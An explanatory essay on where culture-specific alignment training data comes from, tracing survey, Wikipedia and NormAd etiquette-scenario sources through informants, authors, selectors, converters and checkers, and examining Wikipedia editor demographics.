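# Whose account of a culture ends up in value-alignment training data

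## What culture-specific alignment data is and who has a hand in it

Culture-specific alignment data is text that developers use to train a language model to follow the values and norms of a particular culture. Some of it comes from opinion surveys, some from encyclopedia articles with titles like "Culture of Turkey", and some from short stories about everyday situations, each with a verdict on whether the behaviour is acceptable. Every line starts with someone who reported a custom or an opinion, and usually several other people or programs then recorded, selected and reworked it. Members of the culture may have done most of this work or very little of it.

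### Why developers train models on cultural data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. Much of this later training serves value alignment, the effort to make a model act in accordance with human values. Developers show the model answers they approve of, or have people rate its answers and train it to produce answers like the ones rated highly. Both stages can introduce bias, which Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, call "knowledge bias" when it comes from pretraining text and "alignment bias" when it comes from preferences.

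*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if most raters come from societies psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), the training signal favours their assumptions over other people's.

The tilt depends little on where a model's developer is based. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral intuitions and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries over several decades. They compared the answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American respondents, and the models resembled the Americans more on both. A Chinese origin narrowed the gap on the survey questions by about a tenth. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, helped only slightly. In *The American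 Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that most leaned towards the United States when the prompt specified no culture.

Naming a country has a much larger effect when a model is asked to estimate a population's answers than when it answers for itself. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models to estimate how a whole population would answer ten World Values Survey items. They then placed the estimates on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates landed on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from countries' real positions. Placing every country in the middle of the map would have given a smaller error, 0.40. When the prompt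 named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The two studies used different models and methods, but their results are compatible if a model can describe Chinese respondents fairly well and still answer like an American when it answers for itself.

Cultural fine-tuning aims to close that gap between describing and doing. The usual fine-tuning data also contains little cultural text, which gives developers another reason to add it at this stage. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tagged 5.6 million samples from public datasets. Text with explicit cultural content made up 65% of a pretraining set, 12% of a set for teaching models to follow instructions, 18% of a set of rated answers and under 1% of a set for training reasoning. Part of that drop comes from how the text was counted, since the tagger read whole documents in the pretraining set but only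 the prompts in the later ones. The reasoning set is also nearly all mathematics. Still, developers who want cultural material in fine-tuning will mostly have to add it themselves.

Fine-tuning a full copy of the model for every culture would be expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on for that culture. In the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, up to a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, B and A together hold about half a million numbers, or 3% of W's 16.8 million. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained one adapter of this rank for each of ten cultures. Anything an adapter adds about a culture comes from the text somebody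 supplied to train it.

### Survey answers, encyclopedic descriptions and scenario descriptions

In Tarvia, an invented country, a guest turns down the first glass of tea and accepts the second. The main kinds of source would record this custom very differently.

A survey would ask about this indirectly, with a question like "How important is it to you to be a good host?" and an answer like "Very important." Surveys have a great advantage in sampling, because a well-run one asks thousands of people and can weight their answers to match the population. But the answer leaves out the tea, so it gives a model nothing to act on. Adilazuarda and colleagues also raise an old worry from social psychology, that people's stated attitudes often don't match their behavior.

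An encyclopedic description gives a general account of a culture: "Hospitality is central to Tarvian culture, and guests traditionally decline the first offer of tea." It states the custom and perhaps some of its history, but it refers to Tarvian guests as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether nine in ten of them do this or two in ten.

A scenario description applies the custom to a particular case: "Dana visits a colleague at home. He offers her tea, and she accepts at once. Is what Dana did socially acceptable? No." Of the three lines, this one is closest to what a model has to do in use, which is to judge particular situations, and it leaves the least room for doubt.

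### Five roles between a custom and a training example

An account of a culture passes through up to five roles before it reaches a model. An informant reports the custom, an author writes it down, a selector picks the text, a converter turns it into training examples and a checker approves them. One person can fill several roles, and a language model can fill some. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 320 papers that contribute cultural datasets and found two dominant ways of making them. In one, people work from books, websites and other existing sources. In the other, language models generate or expand material together with people, who often only verify the result.

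Here is the Tarvian tea on its way through.

| Role | The account as it leaves their hands |
|---|---|
| Informant | "At my grandmother's you said no to the first glass, in case she was short of tea. She laughed and poured it anyway." |
| Author | "In Tarvia, guests traditionally refuse the first offer of tea. Many younger people in the cities no longer do." |
| Selector | "In Tarvia, guests traditionally refuse the first offer of tea." |
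| Converter | Rule: refuse the first offer of tea. Story: Dana accepts at once. Acceptable? No. |
| Checker | Approved. The story and the label match the rule. |

The informant draws on her memory of one household. She also explains that refusing tea gives a host who has run short a way out, but nobody after her keeps this reason. Anthropologists call an account that records people's own explanations a thick description, and one that says only that people of type X do Y a thin one. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) brought this distinction into the field. Losing the reason has practical effects, because a model that had learned it could work out that nobody needs to refuse tea in a café.

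The author drops the grandmother and her laugh, and adds a nation and the word "traditionally". She also adds the young people in the cities, a true and useful detail, presumably because she talked to more than one informant. So writing up an account can add to it as well as remove detail. Either way, the author shapes what she describes. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recalls an argument from 1980s anthropology that writers construct a culture as they write about it, rather than discovering it "out there".

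The selector may do the most damage, even though he changes no words. He may have kept only the first sentence of each paragraph, or only what made Tarvia distinctive, and either choice leaves out the young city people. Choosing a whole source leaves people out on a larger scale. Reddit, X and Wikipedia mostly represent Western, male, urban and digitally literate users, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, and Mihalcea and colleagues estimate that 37% of the world's population belongs to groups with little or no internet access. A selector who starts from the web has already missed most of what those people might have said.

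The converter turns a habit into a rule that people can break. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), for example, used GPT-4 as the converter to build a collection of scenarios from an online etiquette guide. Under one of its rules for Egypt, it is correct to leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation. In the accompanying story, Michael empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. His behavior is labeled "No", although the rule describes one way of being polite and he chose another with the same intention.

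Provenance also tends to disappear during conversion. The template that Adilazuarda and colleagues used for Wikipedia text in their adapters has fields for the task, the culture's name and the description, but none for the author, date or region.

What the checker catches depends on the question she is asked. If she is asked whether Dana's story follows from the rule, she can honestly say yes, but so could someone who has never met a Tarvian. NormAd's crowd workers, who came from the United States, Mexico and India, mainly answered this kind of question about 75 countries. If a Tarvian checker were instead asked whether she would mind a guest doing this, she might say that it depends on the host. Even then, her answer might be lost, because many datasets settle disagreement by majority vote. If two older checkers say no and a younger one disagrees, the recorded answer is "No".

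### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Nobody in this chain has had to say who the Tarvians are, which is normal. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used proxies from their data. Of 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. These proxies are practical because surveys are sorted by country, web text is sorted by language, and a developer needs some signal for when to switch an adapter on.

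The cultural groupings can be odd. In the ten-adapter experiment, Iraq and Jordan represent Arab culture, and Argentina and Mexico represent Spanish culture. Yet a Wikipedia passage in the same study's data describes Arab culture as covering the whole region from the Atlantic to the Arabian Sea. The study acknowledges in a footnote that culture is more nuanced than these groupings.

Using a language to represent a culture usually obscures the smaller or poorer communities that speak it. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) states the working assumption that a language stands for its dominant culture, as French brings to mind France before Senegal. Sahu and colleagues found that, of the culturally marked Portuguese text with an identifiable location in their pretraining set, 74% concerns Brazil and 11% Portugal, with no African country in the top five. Arabic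 text is spread more evenly, with Egypt first at 19%, so "Arabic" does not refer to a single place. One culture can also span several languages, as *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) notes of the Nordic countries.

A country label hides divisions among the country's people. Researchers rarely use caste as a category, for example, and Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest this is because researchers' categories come from Western debates about diversity. Migrants and their descendants may fit neither the label of the country their family left nor that of the country they live in. National averages can mislead even about the majority. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, the average Chinese answers to a moral questionnaire were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents.

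Cultural datasets also miss change over time. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object in *Culture is Not Trivia* that these datasets stay fixed while cultures change. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries across two decades of surveys, and in six of them the direction of cultural change clearly reversed.

The stand-ins still have some value. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats them as partial views of a culture, and the map experiment supports this, since naming a country removed roughly two thirds of the models' error. A country name is a reasonable guide to where a developer should look for accounts, but a poor guide to whom any one account covers.

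### Accuracy, completeness and standing

Three separate questions apply to any account of a culture, and people who build datasets often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Someone can check the account by watching whether Tarvian guests refuse the first glass, or by asking enough people, and can correct the text if it is wrong.

No account of a culture is complete, so it is more useful to ask whether the omissions matter for the intended use and whether they keep affecting the same people. The selector's sentence about tea is accurate but incomplete, and it will still cause a model that advises visitors to the capital to get things wrong.

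Whether an account of a culture is accurate is a separate question from whether the person giving it has the standing to do so. A scholar abroad may be right about every detail of Tarvian hospitality without any claim to speak for Tarvians, while a village elder whom everyone accepts as a spokesman may misremember. Correcting the scholar's facts or lengthening her article does not give Tarvians a say in it. Theories of representation differ on what does confer standing.

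In a made-up case from Mihalcea and colleagues, an eleven-year-old Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models, and it proposes the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, citing his significant role in the country's history. The reason is accurate, but the answer leaves out what his rule did to Romanians. Adding a sentence could fix that omission. It would not settle whether Romanians had any part in choosing historical importance as the system's measure of a role model.

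Official accounts of a culture raise a similar difficulty. Haslett and colleagues note that China requires models made there to embed socialist values. A state can give such an account the force of law, but that doesn't mean the people it describes would recognise it as theirs.

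## Tracing a training set back to the people who wrote it

A researcher traces a training set backwards, starting with an example in the exact form the model saw. They find the source of its text and read how the makers of that source describe their own work. If the makers took their material from somebody else, the researcher examines that earlier source in the same way. For each source, they record who wrote the text, for which readers, and who had the power to change it. They continue until they identify the people who wrote the original text or reach a gap in the record.

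The ten-adapter study is a good one to practise on because its appendix includes the article titles, most of the text counts and the templates. Adilazuarda and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology. They trained adapters on the World Values Survey, Wikipedia and NormAd, the scenario collection by Rao and colleagues, using each source alone and in combinations. They added Wikipedia and NormAd in the hope that "more objective narratives of culture" would help where survey answers fell short. In their limitations section, they are more cautious, acknowledging that Wikipedia reflects editorial biases and that NormAd consists of curated examples, and tracing the sources supports that caution.

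NormAd deserves the closest look because it supplies the most text. Across the ten cultures, its 1,133 scenarios come to about 390,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), while the 2,182 Wikipedia sentences come to about 87,000. In Spanish, NormAd supplies twenty times as much text as Wikipedia. NormAd examples are long because the template gives the culture and country, a background passage, a rule of thumb, the story and an explanation, in that order. The background passage comes from the Cultural Atlas, the online etiquette guide on which NormAd is based. The adapters are therefore trained on the guide's own prose as well as the stories. The same passage is probably repeated many times, since stories about one country's table manners can share a background.

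### Ten Wikipedia articles and the populations they stand for

The study uses one Wikipedia article per culture. This table pairs each article with the population the study names for that adapter, and gives the number of sentences and NormAd scenarios.

| Adapter | Population named | Wikipedia article | Sentences | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Iraq, Jordan | Arab culture | 257 | 239 |
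| Bengali | Bangladesh | Culture of Bengal | 127 | 33 |
| Chinese | China | Chinese culture | 388 | 134 |
| English | United States | Culture of England | 434 | 209 |
| German | Germany | Culture of Germany | 171 | 76 |
| Greek | Greece | Culture of Greece | 250 | 69 |
| Korean | South Korea | Culture of Korea | 150 | 27 |
| Portuguese | Brazil | Culture of Portugal | 186 | 77 |
| Spanish | Argentina, Mexico | Culture of Spain | 76 | 234 |
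| Turkish | Turkey | Culture of Turkey | 143 | 35 |

Only Germany, Greece and Turkey get an article about that country alone. Four articles, including "Arab culture", cover a wider area than the population's own. "Culture of Bengal" covers Bangladesh and two Indian states, and according to its opening paragraph, Bangladeshi culture grew distinct from mainstream Bengali culture after partition.

The remaining three articles describe countries other than the ones they represent. The article on Portugal represents Brazil, the one on England represents the United States, and Argentina and Mexico share 76 sentences on Spain. English Wikipedia has an article on the culture of Brazil, so a lack of material does not explain the choice of Portugal.

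Adilazuarda and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch, which a reader can see only by comparing the list of articles near the end of the appendix with the list of countries in the main text. It may well be a simple mistake. The study reuses the set-up of CultureLLM, an earlier project that trained models on survey answers, and Brazilian respondents are a natural choice to represent Portuguese speakers in a survey. The appendix, however, labels its encyclopedia sources by language and lists the article on Portugal under "Portuguese Culture". Someone probably looked for articles to fit ten language names, though this is a guess. Anyone who combines datasets by language could easily make the same mistake.

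The effect of the mismatch on the results is unknown. Measuring it would require training a second Portuguese adapter on "Culture of Brazil" with everything else unchanged, which the study did not do.

The accounts almost certainly come from English Wikipedia, whose editors need not live in any of the countries described. The article titles and printed samples are in English, and the sample on Arab culture matches the opening of the English article word for word. A reader could also mistake the row names in the table of text counts, such as "Arabic" and "Spanish", for the languages of the text. The study records no date or revision number for its copies. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so one revision number per article would have let anyone look up exactly what the adapters learned from and who had worked on it.

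Adilazuarda and colleagues chose the articles for their detail on norms and social practices as well as history, but the current version of "Culture of Spain" is mostly about literature, painting, cinema, languages, food, football and schools. It mentions Latin America mainly as a region that Spain influenced. A reader would learn very little about what people in Madrid find rude, and even less about Mexico City.

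"Arab culture" has passages on family, honor and relations between men and women that rely heavily on *Understanding Arabs*, a handbook by the American linguist Margaret Nydell. One quoted passage explains Arab families by contrast with the "extreme individualism we see in North America". The "we" shows that its author was writing for North American readers. The passages may still be accurate, but part of what an adapter for Iraq and Jordan learned about Arab family life came from books that explain Arabs to outsiders.

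### Which countries the scenarios come from

The scenario counts have a similar problem. NormAd contains 2,633 scenarios for 75 countries, about 35 each. The Korean, Bengali and Turkish adapters each got 27 to 35 scenarios, roughly one country's worth. The Portuguese adapter got 77, enough for two countries, perhaps Brazil and Portugal. The Arabic adapter got 239, which Iraq and Jordan could have supplied only if each had more than three times the average number of scenarios.

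The samples in the appendix also support this. Adilazuarda and colleagues print three pieces of NormAd text, from Egypt, Spain and the United Kingdom, and none of these is a population the study names.

The evidence is stronger for English. Rao and colleagues sort their 75 countries into eight clusters. Their English-speaking cluster contains 209 scenarios, the same number used to train the English adapter, so the study probably used the whole cluster. One of the Atlas headings that NormAd files under basic etiquette is "Māori etiquette", which presumably belongs to New Zealand. The adapter meant for the United States may therefore have been trained on norms for guests of the Māori.

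A developer could repair this in minutes, since every NormAd example carries a country label.

### The Cultural Atlas and its readers

Rao and colleagues took the etiquette in these scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, which they describe as resting on "global community interviews". On its *Our Process* page, the Cultural Atlas thanks community members and organisations "throughout Australia" and describes the contributors as members of the Australian community from diverse backgrounds. As far as the page shows, the researchers interviewed Egyptians in Australia, although "global" suggests they interviewed them in Egypt.

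The Atlas was made to serve Australian needs. SBS, Australia's multicultural public broadcaster, started it in 2016 with an education provider and a New South Wales government agency. According to the Atlas's *About* page, the goal is to improve social cohesion in Australia. Its two named researchers both work on cultural diversity. One has worked with more than 40 migrant community groups across the country, and the other specialises in Asian history, culture and religion. The Atlas has a profile for each migrant population in the Australian government's records, which is why Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Palestinian Territories have their own profiles.

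Researchers read about the country, interview community members and revise their draft of the profile. Community members, academics and other outside experts then read the text and comment on it. After publication, anyone can send in a correction, which the researchers promise to review. This is careful work by the standards of cultural training data. People from the culture supply information and also see how the author used it, which few datasets allow, but final approval rests with SBS, an Australian broadcaster.

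The Cultural Atlas warns that its profiles describe how people communicate relative to an Australian norm. If a profile describes Tarvians as indirect, it means they are more indirect than Australians, and a neighbouring people might find them blunt. The Australian norm probably also affects which customs the profiles include, although the Atlas doesn't warn about this. An Australian reader needs to be told about the second glass of tea, but not that Tarvians knock before entering a bedroom, because Australians do that too. The profiles are therefore likely to leave out whatever Tarvians and Australians share, and a model trained on them would get a picture of Tarvia made up of its differences from Australia.

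The Atlas gives extra attention to groups that Australians are more likely to meet, such as those with the money or connections to emigrate. Its example is a religious minority that makes up a small part of a country's population but a large part of its migrants in Australia. Suppose one in ten Tarvians belongs to such a minority, but most Tarvians in Melbourne do. A profile that focuses on the minority's feast days would be useful to a nurse in Melbourne but would mislead a developer who takes it as an account of Tarvia.

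The Atlas also cautions that people who left decades ago may understand their country differently from those who live there now, and that its profiles fit second-generation migrants less well. It describes only dominant practices. It mentions minorities but does not profile each of them, and it acknowledges that some of their members may feel misrepresented by a national label.

For these reasons, the Atlas tells readers to use it as a guide to the surroundings a first-generation migrant probably knew, and never as a basis for expecting a particular person to behave in a particular way. Training examples do close to the opposite, because they describe something a person does and require a verdict on it.

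### From an Atlas profile to a verdict

Rao and colleagues took only the etiquette section of each profile. The Atlas also covers family, religion, business culture and core concepts, where a reader would look for the reasons behind the manners. The etiquette sections list roughly five to ten norms under each heading. Rao and colleagues regrouped the headings into basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts. Some of the material was much broader than its new heading. They put *taarof*, the Iranian art of polite refusal and insistence, under basic etiquette with tipping and pub manners.

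GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, then wrote a value, a rule of thumb and a story of up to five sentences for each case. It wrote nine stories per heading for each country, of which three follow a norm, three break one and three are neutral.

Rao and colleagues print the instructions they gave the model, which reveal several editorial decisions that a user of the finished dataset would never notice. One required each rule to describe something appropriate in the given country but "inappropriate in other cultures". The Atlas also favours what is distinctive, but here the preference is an explicit instruction. It excludes any custom that Egyptians share with Greeks, however much it matters to Egyptians.

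GPT-4-turbo also had to leave out any action involving discrimination or inequality, although the instructions describe both as "deeply rooted in some cultures". This exclusion is defensible, since few people would want a model to learn that women should eat after the men. But GPT-4-turbo decided which customs count as discriminatory, without input from any Egyptians or Greeks.

The stories could not mention a nationality, a place, a tradition or a reason. A Jewish wedding had to become "the wedding". Rao and colleagues had a good reason for removing these details, because they were building a test in which a model first sees a story without any cultural clue and then has to adapt when someone names a country. The results can look odd. In a story for India, Alice passes Mark a plate of food with her right hand. In the British sample that appeared in the ten-adapter study, Elena texts her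 friend Tom before she visits and asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time.

The neutral stories are stranger training material. GPT-4-turbo wrote them from the norms of a different cluster of countries, so that the story would have nothing to do with the rule. They make up 815 of the 2,633 scenarios, or 31%. If the study used the whole English-speaking cluster, 59 of the 209 stories behind its English adapter were based on customs from outside the English-speaking world.

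Rao and colleagues say their benchmark measures how well models adapt and does not prescribe cultural standards. But using it as training data makes it prescribe them. Elena's story went through an Australian guide to migrants' customs and an American test of language models before it reached the adapter for the United States, and nobody along the way had set out to describe Americans.

### What NormAd's checkers checked

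GPT-4 first checked each story against its rule in three passes, and stories by GPT-4-turbo that failed were sent back to be rewritten. This left 2,726 scenarios. GPT-4 then looked for rules that the Atlas did not support and values that did not summarize their rule, and Rao and colleagues removed another 93 scenarios. Models from the same family wrote the stories and did most of the filtering. Two Indian graduate students reviewed GPT-4's judgments on 144 cases. Their agreement with GPT-4 was perfect on one question and high on the other.

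For the second check, Rao and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Sixty-nine workers from the United States, Mexico and India passed the qualification. Each of 300 scenarios, about a ninth of the collection, went to three workers, who compared the scenario's parts with one another.

| What the workers compared | Majority approved |
|---|---|
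| The rule with the Atlas text | 86% |
| The value with the rule | 93% |
| The value with the Atlas text | 76% |
| The story with the rule | 90% |
| The label with the story and the rule | 87% |

None of these comparisons tests the Atlas itself. The last line matters most for training. In 13% of the sample, the majority did not confirm the label even when shown the rule. If the sample is typical, about one label in eight would fail this fairly easy test.

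People judged stories about their own culture in only one part of the work. Rao and colleagues asked three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea to judge a dozen stories about their own country. The students saw the country's name and a general value, such as respect for the host, but no rule. Their majority verdict matched the label in about nine cases out of ten, which is somewhat reassuring. The exception was the South Korean students, who agreed with only 60% of the labels that marked a story as a breach of manners. The samples are tiny, so this may be chance.

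The study measured how well humans do on the test, so it treated the dataset's labels as correct by definition. When Korean students found acceptable what the dataset called unacceptable, their score fell and the label stayed the same. For a developer who wants to train on NormAd, though, these results are the only direct evidence of whether the labels are right.

That evidence covers two of the ten cultures in the adapter study, Chinese and Korean. NormAd reports no checkers from Bangladesh, Germany, Greece, Brazil, Turkey or any Arab country. The workers from Mexico and the United States could have judged their own countries' customs, but nobody asked them to.

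The Atlas's safeguards also don't extend to copies of its content. If a reader in Cairo writes to the Atlas about leaving food on the plate, its researchers will review the comment and may change the profile, but the rule in NormAd and any adapter trained on it will stay the same.

### Who answers the survey and who writes its questions

The World Values Survey looks like the easiest of these sources to trace, because its data come from the people it describes. Teams in each country interview a sample of adult residents, so the informants for Iraq live in Iraq, unlike those for the Wikipedia article and the Atlas.

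But respondents do not choose the topics. An international network of social scientists writes one master questionnaire, and national teams translate it. The survey began in 1981 as an offshoot of a study of European values, and the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart led it for decades.

Adilazuarda and colleagues print three of the survey items. One reads "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". The other two are about making one's parents proud and whether men make better political leaders than women. Respondents can agree or disagree with each, strongly or not. An Iraqi grandmother who thinks the children will be fine because she looks after them can tick "disagree", but the survey doesn't record her reason or her view that the question leaves out half the household.

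The case for asking everyone the same questions is strong, since answers from Iraq and Brazil could not otherwise be compared, and a question written for one country might make no sense in another. But anything a people cares about that the questionnaire omits will be missing from the data. Respondents give the answers, but researchers choose the topics and the words available, so the claim that survey data lets a culture speak for itself is true only of the answers.

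NormAd also draws on the World Values Survey. Rao and colleagues took their eight clusters from the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of countries built from answers to the survey. When GPT-4-turbo used a norm from a "different" culture for a neutral story, the map determined which cultures counted as different.

Several people and programs process the answers between the interview and the adapter. Adilazuarda and colleagues followed CultureLLM's method, which treats a culture's average opinion as the right answer, even though the average can be an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose that 55% of Tarvians strongly agree with the item about working mothers, which counts as 1, and 45% strongly disagree, which counts as 4. The average is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.35. The nearest option is 2, "agree", so the adapter learns mild agreement from a country that is sharply divided. Pooling Argentines with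 Mexicans in one adapter adds to this distortion.

CultureLLM's method also expands the data by generating new versions of the questions with the same meaning. A respondent's answer is then paired with wording she never heard. If the new wording shifts the emphasis even slightly, the answer may no longer be one she would give. In the standard version of the experiment, all ten adapters learned from questions in English. Adilazuarda and colleagues also made a version in each adapter's own language, but they do not discuss who or what translated it.

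### Where other cultural datasets get their text

CultureAtlas comes from Wikipedia and is unrelated to the Australian guide with a similar name. Its builders started from articles on cultural topics and followed the links to further pages, which let them cover regions and ethnic groups within countries. This partly solves the problem of the single national article. Nobody can read the edit histories of thousands of pages by hand, but a program can identify the editors because Wikipedia logs every edit.

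Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* with a pipeline that gathered about 12,000 cultural descriptors from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit, all starting from users' stories about themselves. The data preserve some of the disagreement about a custom, where NormAd has a single label. They are also closer to the informant than an encyclopedia is, but it is hard to know who the informant is. A comment about tea in Tarvia may come from a Tarvian, a tourist who spent a weekend there or a Tarvian's cousin in Toronto, and a username seldom shows which.

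CultureLLM draws only on the survey. Its designers started with 50 survey items and generated the rest of the training text from them. So a sentence in that training set may have no human author, even though the opinion attached to it comes from people who were interviewed.

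## Finding out who edits Wikipedia's accounts of cultures

Wikipedia's software logs every change to every article, with the time and the account responsible. Editors don't have to give their name, nationality or native language, so a reader of the log for "Culture of Turkey" might learn that one account added four paragraphs in 2009, but not whether its owner had ever lived in Turkey. To learn more about editors, some researchers ask them about themselves, and others work out where edits come from. Both methods describe editors as a group, so a developer who has a particular article in a training set also needs to check that article's own history.

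### What editors report about themselves

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, surveys active editors every two years. It collected the answers for its 2024 report in March and April of that year, according to its *Community Insights* page. Of the editors who responded worldwide, 80% were men, 14% were women, 5% described themselves as gender diverse and 4% preferred not to say. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer.

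Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation that has university students write Wikipedia articles as coursework, compares the same survey's US figures with the 2020 census. Black people make up 14.2% of the population and 3% of editors, while Hispanic people make up 19.5% of the population and 3.2% of editors. Wiki Education has an interest in this gap because it raises money to narrow it, but the editor figures come from the Foundation.

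Shares this small make it hard to tell whether anything is changing. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023) reported that 1.1% of American editors in an earlier wave were Black. In a sample of 300 Americans, a rise from 1.1% to 3% would mean nine people instead of three. The two comparisons also use different figures for the Black share of the population, 11.6% and 14.2%.

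The Wikimedia Foundation sent out the next survey on 16 April 2026. In June its planning page, *Community Insights 2026*, still listed cleaning and weighting the responses as work to be done, so the 2024 shares are the ones to use until the new report appears.

These surveys miss some of the people who matter most for accounts of a culture. The Foundation invites a sample of active editors through Wikipedia's email function, which cannot reach people who edit without an account. Miquel, Laniado and Kaltenbrunner (2021) studied fifteen language editions and found that about a quarter of each covers its speakers' own places, history and people. Unregistered editors were the group most drawn to this local material. The surveys also leave out people who stopped editing years ago, who may have written much of an article's text.

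### Correcting for people who do not answer

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer a survey resemble those who don't. But if one group is more willing to answer than another, the results are distorted, which statisticians call non-response bias. Researchers usually can't measure this bias because they know nothing about the people who didn't answer, but Wikipedia researchers were lucky enough to be able to measure it in one case.

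In the autumn of 2008, the Wikimedia Foundation and an institute of the United Nations University put a notice on every Wikipedia page inviting visitors to fill in a questionnaire. Newspapers reported its finding that fewer than 13% of contributors were women. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) examined who had answered. Respondents were about 0.4% of the site's visitors during the six days of the survey, and the editors who responded were 6.8% of everyone who had ever contributed. Native speakers of Russian made up 24.3% of respondents, although the Russian edition had only 2.5% of the readership, and nobody could explain why.

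Luckily, the questionnaire had gone to readers as well as editors. A few weeks later the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, telephoned a representative sample of US adults and asked whether they used Wikipedia. Women made up 49% of American readers in the telephone survey but only 39.9% in the online questionnaire. So women who read Wikipedia had been less willing than men to fill in the questionnaire, and Hill and Shaw could estimate by how much.

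They combined the two groups of American readers and estimated each person's probability *p* of answering the questionnaire, based on age, sex, education, and whether the person was married, a parent, a student or an immigrant. They then weighted each respondent by 1/*p*, so someone half as likely to answer as another respondent counts twice as much.

In their model, being a woman lowered the log odds of answering by 0.31, which multiplies the odds by *e*^−0.31, or 0.733. Since hardly anyone answered, odds and probabilities are almost the same here, so each woman's response should count 1/0.733 = 1.36 times as much as a man's. Of every 1,000 American editors who answered the questionnaire, 178 were women. With this weighting, the women count as 243 and the men as 822, so women make up 22.8%. The full model, which also adjusts for the other characteristics, gives 22.7%.

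| Share of editors who were | US, as reported | US, corrected | All countries, as reported | All countries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Married | 30.9% | 36.3% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| Parents | 16.4% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| Immigrants | 12.1% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Students | 46.0% | 38.5% | 47.7% | 40.3% |

The corrected estimates show more parents and fewer students among editors than the reported figures do. The share of American editors who are parents rises from 16.4% to 27.6%, which may matter more for accounts of family life than the change in the share who are women.

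The correction assumes that willingness to answer varies only with the characteristics in the model, and that editors differ in willingness the same way American readers do. Hill and Shaw say they cannot test either assumption. The second is doubtful outside the United States, as the large number of Russian answers suggests. It could also fail for women. If women who edit have had to put up with more to stay, they may be unusually committed and answer more often than the men, in which case the original 12.7% was too high. Hill and Shaw think this less likely because the questionnaire also counted people who had given up editing.

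Later editor surveys cannot be checked this way because they include only editors. Hill and Shaw urged the Foundation to give the same questionnaire to a sample of readers. The Foundation now surveys readers every year, but separately from editors.

In 2024, 80% of respondents were men and 14% were women. By a rough calculation, if editors were equally split between men and women, men would need to be nearly six times as likely as women to answer the survey to produce those figures. In 2008, male readers were 1.36 times as likely to answer as female readers. We can therefore safely conclude that most editors are men, but not whether women make up 14% or 18% of them.

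Having mostly male editors does not determine what an edition contains, though. Most biographies on Welsh Wikipedia are about women, according to research quoted in The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. On English Wikipedia, the share rose from under 16% to 20% in ten years, after volunteers organized to increase it.

### Where the edits come from

An editor's country is usually more informative than the editor's sex for accounts of a culture, though the evidence on country is older. The geographers Mark Graham, Ralph Straumann and Bernie Hogan spent three years at the Oxford Internet Institute on the research for *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (2015). They traced edits to 708,000 articles about places, in 44 language editions, from Wikipedia's start in 2001 to February 2013. Nearly half of the edits came from the United Kingdom, the United States,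 France, Germany and Italy, according to the press release *Wikipedia world view 'shaped by editors in the West'* (2015). More edits came from the Netherlands than from all of Africa.

The Oxford Internet Institute's earlier post *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (2014) separates two things that such totals combine: how much of the editing about a region comes from inside it, and how much of the editing done from a region is about that region.

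| Region | Edits about the region that come from within it | The region's own edits that stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 25% | 67% |
| Middle East and North Africa | about 25% | 36–60% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | about 25% | 36–60% |
| Asia | about half | 73–80% |
| Europe and North America | about 75% | 73–80% |
| Oceania | about 75% | 36–60% |

Graham and colleagues conclude in their 2015 article that editors in poorer regions tend to write about richer ones instead of their own. That fits the Middle East and North Africa better than sub-Saharan Africa. The row for sub-Saharan Africa shows that editors there made two thirds of their edits to articles about their own region, but they were too few to outweigh everyone else.

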